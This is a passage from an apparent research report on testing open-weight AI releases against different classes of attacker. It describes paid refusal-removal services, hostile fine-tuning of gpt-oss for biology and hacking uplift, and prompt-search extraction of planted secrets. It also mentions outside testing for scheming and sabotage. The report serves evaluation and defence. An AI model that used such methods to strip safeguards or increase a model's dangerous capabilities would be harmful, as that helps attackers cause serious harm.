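An attacker can avoid even that by paying a company to run the modified model. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, a start-up called Abliteration launched such a model at the end of August. It had removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that same month, while preserving the model's abilities in reasoning and programming. The company markets the model for offensive hacking and security testing. According to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026), the service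 costs $20 a month. A subscriber only sends text, as a prompting attacker does, but to a model that someone else has already altered.

Hosting restores some control. Abliteration still blocks sexual material involving children and text about self-harm, and a hosting company can keep records and close accounts. Someone planning a serious crime may not want to leave records with a business that the police can reach. The reply therefore holds best for attackers who are poor, unskilled and anxious to stay hidden. It is much weaker for those who lack only one of money, skill or caution, and it weakens further as hardware becomes cheaper and capable models become smaller.

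Sharing also affects the comparison with existing models. In the worked example, giving the inference-control attacker the fine-tuned versions of both models could cut the margin from 13 tasks to 8. The release would then pass, even though this attacker could complete at least 17 more tasks with the new model than before.

So far, people mostly share models with their refusals removed, a change that is cheap and popular and adds no knowledge to the model. Nobody has shown that people share expensive improvements in dangerous skills just as freely. OpenAI's testers imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who trains a model to be better at biology or hacking. A state or criminal group that spent that much would have reasons to keep the model to itself, though a company selling hacking tools might not, and the files could leak.

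Evaluators could therefore set two budgets, one for whoever modifies the model and one for whoever uses it. For removing refusals, the first budget should match the resources of the most capable person or company likely to publish the modified model, even if the developer worries mainly about amateurs. The second should cover only running the modified model or subscribing to it. For expensive training in dangerous skills, the evaluator has to judge whether the model's owner would share it. If not, the same attacker may need both budgets.

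## What testing can establish about a class of attackers

Evaluators define a class of attackers by what an attacker may do and how much they may spend. A claim that a model resists this class covers every attacker who fits the definition, but testers can only try the attacks they think of and have time to run.

A successful attack can refute the claim, but one win in the release game may not be enough, because the claim allows each attacker a small chance ε of winning. If ε is 5% and testers try 40 different attacks, they might see two lucky wins even if the claim is true, so they should repeat any winning attack with a new training run and new tasks. If the attack wins in three of five repeats, the claim is almost certainly false, since an attack with a 5% chance of winning would win at least three times in only about one of every 860 sets of five.

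Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. Repeating an attack helps rule out luck. If it fails 59 times in a row, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 5%. But repeating it doesn't show whether a different attack would succeed. Failed attacks support the claim that no attacker in the class can succeed only when the testers would probably have found a successful attack if one existed.

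Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a successful attack exists. If the testers would find an existing attack 90% of the time, their failure to find one lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%, though the two test reports could look identical. Re-tests of tamper-resistant safeguards, in which outsiders broke defences that had survived their inventors' attacks, suggest that the 20% detection rate is often closer to the truth.

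### Checking a leak and certifying that there is none

The same gap appears in how much computing each task needs. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study a language model that should never reveal certain protected content, such as a password. The attacker sends one prompt of limited length. The model, the rule for picking words and the judge stay fixed. The judge is an efficient program that looks only at the output, while the analyst has a complete description of the model.

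Checking a leak that someone has found is easy. The analyst runs the model on the same prompt with the same random choices and applies the judge. The other tasks are much harder in general:

| Task | What has to be true | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check a reported leak | This prompt leaks | Polynomial time |
| Decide whether a leak exists | Some prompt leaks | NP-complete |
| Certify a model that makes no random choices | No prompt leaks | co-NP-complete |
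| Certify a model that samples its words | No prompt leaks with a probability above a fixed cutoff | co-NP^PP-complete |
| Decide whether a defence exists | Some defence stops every prompt from leaking | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method. To prove the result in the second row, Feng and Stiller build a model that contains a logic puzzle. The model reads each prompt as a list of true-or-false answers, prints the secret if the answers solve the puzzle, and prints something harmless otherwise. A fast way to tell whether such models leak would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any puzzle of this type has a solution.

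A prompt that triggers a leak is short evidence that a model is unsafe. Feng and Stiller prove that safe models do not all have similarly short, easily checked evidence that they never leak, unless NP equals co-NP, which most specialists doubt. Random sampling adds another difficulty, because even for a single prompt the analyst has to work out what share of the possible random choices produce a leak.

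Designing a defence means searching for a change to the model, of limited size, that preserves a given list of harmless answers and stops every leak. Checking each candidate change requires a second search, over all prompts, to certify that the changed model never leaks.

These are worst-case results about general methods, so a particular model may be easy to certify. Feng and Stiller identify one easy family, in which the model combines only nearby words until a single last step pools the whole prompt. With two such pooling steps, certification becomes hard. Commercial language models have many, so they fall outside the easy family, but this does not prove that any given one is hard to certify.

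A trusted filter that replaces every leaking answer with a safe one also gives a guarantee without searching through prompts, but only if users cannot switch the filter off.

The theorems cover attackers who choose a prompt, but not those who fine-tune or edit the weights. Certification is not necessarily harder against those attackers. If a class of attackers is so powerful that it always succeeds, it is easy to determine whether a model resists it, because no model does.

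### How often a clean audit is wrong

Feng and Stiller also measured what limited testing misses. They trained six versions of two Qwen models to know eight invented secrets each and refuse to reveal them. For each of the 48 combinations of model and secret, they ran all 4,096 prompts they could build from a fixed set of phrases. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt extracted the secret.

They could then calculate how a smaller test would have done. A tester who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in about 12 of the 30 leaking combinations. The 18 combinations that did not leak would also pass, so about 30 of the 48 would get a clean result, and roughly two in five of those results would be wrong. Most of the misses came from models that leaked on seven prompts or fewer. Where only one prompt caused a leak, the tester would have needed 3,892 prompts for a 95%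 chance of finding it.

A more sophisticated search does not necessarily solve this problem. Feng and Stiller also ran an automated attack that improves its prompts according to how much of the secret they extract. Of 15 secrets that it failed to extract in 256 queries, ten leaked in response to at least one prompt on the complete list. The attack and the list used different kinds of prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a small budget, but anyone who had relied on the automated attack would have wrongly concluded that those ten secrets could not be extracted.

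Even a complete check of a set of prompts can miss a successful attack. The automated attack extracted one secret that none of the 4,096 prompts had revealed, using a prompt outside that set. The result for that secret also changed when the researchers ran prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, which can slightly alter a model's calculations. Inference-control attackers can choose the group size. They can also choose from far more than 4,096 prompts, since gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 10⁵³ different ten-token prompts.

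### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the most thorough published attempt to test an open-weight model against a strong class of attackers. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has a seven-figure computing budget but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has technical expertise, knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect training data on harmful subjects. To imitate the most capable attackers of this kind, the researchers used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

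They fine-tuned gpt-oss in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The other kind of training aimed to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to browse the web while it reasoned, using public datasets, OpenAI's internal data and expert material. Early runs showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

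To test the model's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a terminal with standard hacking tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

### What the tests found

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

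| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% (gpt-oss exceeded it) | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% (not reached) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% (not reached) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
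| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (not reached) | Worse | Better than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is uncertain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical report published with the release, puts o3 ahead on that test too. The model card covers the released model, whereas Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss did little to improve its hacking ability. On the held-out professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its lead over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four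 points.

Wallace and colleagues looked into the reasons for this result. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too early on promising ideas. Explaining a failure makes it more informative than a score alone, but this explanation also limits what the failure shows, because a better scaffold might correct these weaknesses. The researchers list their simple scaffolds among the study's limitations.

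OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. After comparing it with other open models, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, although they had not fine-tuned the other models. They report that the results contributed to the decision to release.

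### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later published an account of its part in the review. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and the text needed OpenAI's approval. Recommendations had to be feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days.

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. METR did not attack gpt-oss itself or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it asked for a review of its methods because repeating the fine-tuning would have taken so many resources. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss directly and found it less reliable overall than o3.

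METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. The earlier o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the judgment that a model was below High could depend largely on that test. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores, and added the training data containing protocols with deliberate errors. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly, showed how scores changed with more computing per question, and reported results with refusals removed. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as carried out.

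The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI also asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft on this point, because it treats drafts as confidential.

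METR's review therefore gives outsiders good reason to believe that OpenAI's attack was competently designed, but little help in judging how close it came to the limit. METR also notes that its task excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The threat model would not cover, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and published the result for others to build on.

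### The gpt-oss claim in the release game

OpenAI's claim that attackers could not bring gpt-oss to High can be written as a statement in the release game:

*No attacker in class C with budget B has more than a chance ε of turning W into a system that scores τ or higher on the test tasks.*

Wallace and colleagues fixed some of these terms and left others open. The last two rows concern their separate claim about marginal risk.

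| Term | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, W | A nearly finished gpt-oss-120b | Any difference from the released version |
| Class, C | Fine-tuning, with a browser and a terminal | Whether the attacker may also edit weights directly |
| Budget, B | A high computing budget, with seven figures as an example | The exact limit, the amount the testers spent, staff and time |
| Tasks | Named biology and hacking tests | How well they represent real attacks |
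| Judge | Answer keys, scoring guides applied by a model, hidden strings | How often the automated grader is wrong |
| Threshold, τ | Expert scores as a guide | The score at which a model counts as High |
| Chance of winning, ε | Nothing | Any figure |
| Reference system, R | Three open-weight models | Their scores after equal fine-tuning |
| Limit on the margin, Δ | Nothing | How large an advance would count as substantial |

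Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker has a seven-figure budget but cannot train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. A seven-figure budget could be anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker near the top of the range could therefore pay for the computing needed to train such a model. An upper limit of, say, $2 million would have avoided this conflict.

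Because so many of its terms are unspecified, an outsider could not refute the claim. A rival team that raised the ProtocolQA score by ten points would not know whether it had crossed τ or exceeded B. The study supports a narrower claim, that when a skilled team with excellent tools tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, the resulting model trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and fell short of the expert score on three of the four biology tests. This is still much better evidence than a refusal rate because it concerns what the model can do once its refusals are gone. A better way of teaching the model biology would change the result, but a new jailbreak would hardly affect it.

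### How to make a failed attack count for more

A failed attack is good evidence if the testers would probably have found a successful one if one existed. Evaluators could measure this directly by borrowing Feng and Stiller's method of planting secrets. The evaluators would plant weaknesses in some of a set of models, give the testers the whole set, and count how many of the planted weaknesses they find. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the result would be a rough estimate, but most reports currently give no estimate.

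Testers should also choose their attacks after studying the defence, as a real attacker would and as the outsiders who broke TAR did. OpenAI's defence in biology included filtering the training data, so the matching attack would be to train gpt-oss on the kind of text the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try this, but they have indirect evidence that it would achieve little. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way, yet o4-mini scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology after both received anti-refusal training.

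Outside testers have less reason than the developer to stop early, but they may have worse tools. Few organisations could have matched OpenAI's reinforcement learning system in 2025, so an independent attack might well have been weaker. The best arrangement would let outsiders direct an attack that uses the developer's tools and computing power. If that costs too much, a review like METR's is worth having, as long as nobody describes it as an independent test.

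Testers should report both what they spent and what they assumed the attacker could spend. If an attacker has $5 million and the testers spent $200,000, their failure is little evidence that the most expensive attacks in the class would fail too. Testers can reveal such a shortfall by plotting success against effort. If the score is still rising when they run out of money, a richer attacker would do better.

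Wallace and colleagues drew such curves for repeated attempts at the professional hacking puzzles, and fitted this formula to them:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each further attempt adds less if α is smaller. The fitted curve suggests that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Unlike a single score, this estimate helps distinguish between attackers. Wallace and colleagues point out that this many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches public code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

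If a model's score stays flat as one kind of effort increases, evaluators can be reassured only about that kind of effort. In biology, having the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer did not raise the score. Sampling more answers is therefore unlikely to help much, but better training data still could.

The release game requires tasks that are new to the attacker, but a comparison also needs them to be new to the reference model. If the reference model has seen the answers, the new model's lead over it will look too small. TroubleshootingBench reduces this problem by using protocols that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. This is also the test where gpt-oss most clearly beat the other open models, which is a reason to take that result more seriously than the near-ties on the other tests.

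The testers should extend Zhang's rule about fixing the attacker in advance to their whole plan, and register the attacker class, the budget, the tasks, the threshold and when they will stop. A plan kept inside the company offers outsiders little protection, since they cannot check it. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Because new tests make this difficult, it suggests that developers could instead update the thresholds regularly, as long as the public or outside reviewers see the new figures before any evaluation that uses them.

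## Which release decisions each class supports

Besides publishing a model's weights or keeping them secret, a developer can offer the model through a monitored interface, let customers fine-tune it on its own machines, or give the weights to a few people it has checked. Each option exposes the model to different attackers, so a test result that justifies one option may be irrelevant to another.

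### The case for testing tampering first

The argument that developers should test tampering before they publish has three premises:

1. Publishing weights gives everyone who downloads them every kind of access.
2. A good result against one class of attackers is no evidence about attackers with powers outside that class.
3. The evidence for a release has to cover every attacker the release lets in.

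If all three are true, only results that cover tampering, at budgets real attackers have, can support publication.

The first premise holds for nearly every open-weight release today, even though most people can't use all this access. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and few people could run a model that large, let alone retrain it. This limit belongs in the attacker's budget, because it restricts what they can afford without changing what they are allowed to do. The model also comes with its own licence, which can forbid changes to a downloaded file but can't prevent them.

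Two lines of research could eventually make the first premise false. In one, developers train a model so that certain capabilities sit in separate modules, which they can leave out of the published files. In the other, they encrypt the weights so that only authorised users can run or modify them. Tse and colleagues describe both, and note that the first has worked only at small scale and nobody has demonstrated the second on a frontier model.

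The second premise is right that tests which only vary the input give no guarantees, but it understates the evidence they provide. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that these tests give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. That bound can still be informative. If a model has good tools and never refuses but still fails every hacking task, an attacker has no refusals to remove and would have to teach it to hack. Its very low score suggests that this would be a lot of work.

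Kimi K3 shows the danger of relying on this too much. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by training K3 much further, solved 81%. Few attackers could pay for that much training, but anyone who had taken 33.3% as roughly K3's upper limit would have been badly wrong.

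The third premise is the weakest. Developers also have to weigh benefits, and they can reasonably publish a model without knowing what every attacker might do with it. For example, a model that can barely write a working program does not need to be tested against a million-dollar attack. The argument therefore does not show that publishing without tampering tests is always wrong, only that it must be justified by something else, such as the model's obvious weakness or a large benefit, because a refusal rate measured through a chat window cannot justify it.

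### Matching decisions to classes

The table gives the most open release decision that a good result against each attacker class could support. This mapping is this report's inference from the release game and does not come from any law or company policy.

| Attackers the model withstood | Most open decision supported | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| None | Withholding | Filters and monitoring would not stop the successful attacks |
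| Prompting | Monitored interface access | Customers can only send text and have no tools the testers lacked; the weights stay secret |
| Inference control | Monitored interface access, including control of the system prompt, the start of the answer and the sampling | The company can still see requests and close accounts; the weights stay secret |
| Fine-tuning through the company's own service | Hosted fine-tuning | The testers could use every setting the service offers; the company checks what customers train; the weights stay secret |
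| Fine-tuning alone or weight editing alone, with the weights in hand | Vetted access to weights | Recipients will not misuse the model, and thieves cannot get it from them |
| Fine-tuning, weight editing and tools in any combination, with the budget of whoever might share a modified copy | Full publication | The testers would probably have found a successful attack; the tasks represent the feared harm; the result allows for attacks getting cheaper |

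A developer can sometimes justify a release that its test result alone doesn't support if safeguards outside the model cover the remaining risk. For example, a company can offer a model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks if its filters catch the harmful answers. This works in every row except the last, because the developer can't enforce outside safeguards once the weights are published.

Hosted fine-tuning services differ a great deal in how much control they give customers. Some only let customers upload examples. Tinker, a service run by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also lets them choose the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and write their own training loop. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says this access allows more misuse than an ordinary interface but less than publishing the weights, since the provider can monitor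 customers and cut them off. A test limited to uploading examples would not cover what Tinker's customers can do.

This row also assumes that the company can recognise harmful training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects a customer's training data, among other things, and could detect harmful fine-tuning before the model went into use. They built it partly because some attackers use data that is only implicitly harmful, which a simple check of each example may miss. A company without a good detector would have to rely on the model's own resistance to such training.

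The decision to grant vetted access depends mostly on the recipients. They get the same files that publication would release, so a single leak has the same effect as publishing. RAND's attacker levels, which are of little use for weights that anyone can download, are relevant here because attackers would have to steal the weights. Vetted access can be sensible even for a model that fails every tampering test, since the recipients may be the people running those tests. Thinking Machines Lab compares this testing to crash-testing cars.

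### How Thinking Machines decided on Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, its first model, on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had tested the model. Both models were out by the end of the month, when the company explained its reasoning.

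The company's own staff measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. They also tried a broad set of harmful requests, some with tools, and compared harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to find how harmful an attacker could make the models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add "material risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

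The fine-tuning study matters most for the decision to publish the weights, because the internal tests of the unmodified model would have supported only access through an interface. However, Thinking Machines Lab admits that it has not written a complete release standard. It has not specified what evidence should justify each move towards openness, how uncertainty should affect that decision, or which changes should halt it. An outsider therefore cannot tell how large an increase in risk would have counted as material.

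The company considers it "important but not sufficient" for release that a model is no more dangerous than the most capable ones already available. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising and running it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

In the release game, an evaluator can account for this concern by computing the margin at several budgets. Suppose that an attacker with $100,000 can complete 50 of 100 tasks with either a new model or the best existing one. The existing model needs a rack of processors and an engineer, while the new one runs on a laptop. An attacker with $1,000 and no engineer might complete 50 tasks with the new model and 10 with the best alternative they can run. The margin is then zero at $100,000 and 40 tasks at $1,000. An evaluator who tested only the largest budget, assuming that the result applied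 to all attackers, would miss the main effect of the release.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot based its decision on a capability, K3.1 Pro's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it found was improving steadily during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

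Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
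| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the gain since K3, and the model still passed 81% of tasks, which is a high score for a model anyone can download.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's principle: "We aim not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier". Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open weights help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

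The table suggests that the data cuts mattered more than their size implies. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is also an open model. If it is the reference system, K3.1 Pro would have led by 4.8 points without the cuts but trails by 4.7 with them.

That margin applies to someone who uses the model as published, with tools. An attacker who can fine-tune could train security material back into it. The version without the cuts gives a rough idea of what they might regain, although Moonshot included the material throughout a very large training run, and an attacker would be adding it afterwards with far less compute. Moonshot could have measured this by fine-tuning the released model on the removed data and reporting how much training it took to get back to 90.5%. Without that test, its published comparison is better support for offering K3.1 Pro through a monitored interface than for publishing the weights.

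Maier thinks other developers should report the same comparison, which seems right because most who filter their training data publish nothing that lets outsiders see what the filtering achieved.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, published their framework for open-weight releases in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four dimensions:

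- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what oversight;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if by then hospitals have patched their systems and DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

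The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone they should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. To be green, a model must pose a broadly acceptable risk both as published and after hostile fine-tuning. This requirement agrees with the argument from the three premises, and notably, a company that publishes frontier weights has publicly endorsed it.

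The framework measures capability by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, not by how the model behaves on release. It also advises setting lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. But if an evaluator has already fine-tuned the model and measured the result, lowering the threshold to allow for fine-tuning would count the same danger twice. Developers would still have a reason to lower it somewhat, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies.

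The framework's main weakness is that it relies on a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and provides no scale for any of them. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and neither could show that the other was wrong. With the release game, a developer could report the enabling capability as a checkable score for a stated attacker class and budget. Resilience is much harder to measure and would still be left to judgment.

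Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter evaluation for models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort, but the frontier advances, so a model well below it at the end of 2026 may be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier.

### Choosing the reference system

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, and Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with both closed and open ones. The choice of comparison models can decide the outcome. The relevant baseline is the help attackers could get without the new model, and attackers can use a closed model only with its filters, monitoring and account checks in place.

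Testers often remove those protections to measure what a closed model can do. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, with its safeguards disabled, and compared it with K3.1 Pro as released, through its API. This is a fair way to compare capabilities, but ordinary attackers cannot switch off Anthropic's safeguards. If those safeguards usually work, K3.1 Pro gives attackers far more than they could get from Mythos 5, even though the two models scored about the same.

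The institute's simulated networks, or ranges, give a sense of what attackers now have. Each model got ten attempts on the first two ranges and 12 on the third:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with antivirus; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 times | Completed twice |
| Better-protected version; the attacker starts outside | Completed once | Reached step 21 of 23 at best |
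| Secured network with no known way in | Never completed | Never completed |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the third range in every completed run, so the best closed models had already advanced further. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it.

Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per network. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the first two had a planted route to the goal. The testers also did not fine-tune the model, so a tampering attacker might do better.

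### How fast the baseline moves

UK AISI also tracks how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. In July, it gave several models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared each open model with the closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

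The lag has since stayed about the same, but AISI stresses that open models have become more capable. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. In July, by contrast, Moonshot's best open model was far behind. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in British and American tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST reports that K3 failed in all 41 attempts to produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the most capable models succeeded 20 times on average.

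Such changes can reverse a decision based on the margin, even if the developer's model stays the same. If that model would score 75% on Moonshot's exploit test and the limit on the margin is 10 points, the release fails with K3 as the reference, because the margin is about 42 points, but passes with K3.1 Pro, because the margin is −6.

The rule makes sense because withholding a weaker model does little to stop attackers who already have K3.1 Pro. But it also means that a developer whose model fails only has to wait for a less cautious rival to release a stronger one. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the wait may be short. The institute expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open weights during 2027.

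Because the baseline moves, results also go out of date. A developer who computes the margin in September and publishes in December may be comparing its model with a reference that attackers have abandoned. This usually overstates the margin, which favours caution, because the reference has improved in the meantime. But a developer who counts a rival's promised release that never arrives will understate the margin, so the reference should be something attackers can already use.

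### When small increments add up

Small margins can add up to a large increase in risk, as in the earlier example of five releases that each added eight tasks. Developers can also use released models to help train later ones. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. A margin measured on the release date leaves out this effect.

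Evaluators could respond by comparing every release with a fixed older model, or by setting an absolute ceiling on dangerous capability. The scores from Moonshot's test show how much the choice matters. Suppose that the limit on the margin is 10 points and the ceiling is 50%, both invented figures:

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Current reference | 4.7 points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Pass |
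| Fixed reference | 47.7 points above Kimi K3 | Fail |
| Absolute ceiling | 31 points above the ceiling | Fail |

A fixed reference prevents small increases in attackers' capabilities from adding up across releases, but someone has to choose its date, and it becomes less relevant every year. If the reference is a model from 2025, every capable new model will eventually fail the comparison, including models that add nothing to what attackers can already do. Developers will then either ignore the rule or move the date, and moving it lets the small increases add up again.

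A ceiling is easier to defend because it refers to the harm itself. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai sets similar limits, called "red lines", which are outcomes so bad that a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses one. But a ceiling works only if most leading developers observe it. In these invented figures, DeepSeek's model had already passed the ceiling, so Moonshot could have argued with some justification that holding back K3.1 Pro would protect hardly anyone.

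The first developer to pass the ceiling cannot give that reply, because its release changes what every attacker can do. A sensible rule would therefore apply the marginal test below the ceiling and prohibit the first release above it. If a developer breaks the rule, later developers will again be asking what their own models would add. No test that a single developer runs on its own model can fix this weakness.

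A different reply is that increments do not accumulate if defences improve as quickly. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. This could work for hacking, where defenders can patch a flaw, but it is less convincing for biology, where developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer. Thinking Machines Lab also lists how to measure society's readiness as an unanswered question, so for now this reply depends on something nobody can measure.

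### What official rules require

As Tse and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence must still evaluate the model, run adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections if the model poses systemic risk.

"Adversarial testing" can mean anything from trying a few jailbreak prompts to spending a month on hostile fine-tuning. For a model with published weights, only the fine-tuning resembles what the attackers who matter most would do. A regulator who receives a report on adversarial testing should therefore ask what the testers were allowed to do and what budget they had, as well as the score.

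The European rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as its provider, with a provider's duties. A company that retrained an open model for hacking and sold access to it could fall under this rule. The rule will do little to stop a criminal who retrains a model in secret, so the original developer still has to consider that attacker before release.

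NIST's guidance on managing misuse of dual-use foundation models, AI 800-1, is voluntary, so a developer in the United States can publish weights without following it.

### How strict the standard should be

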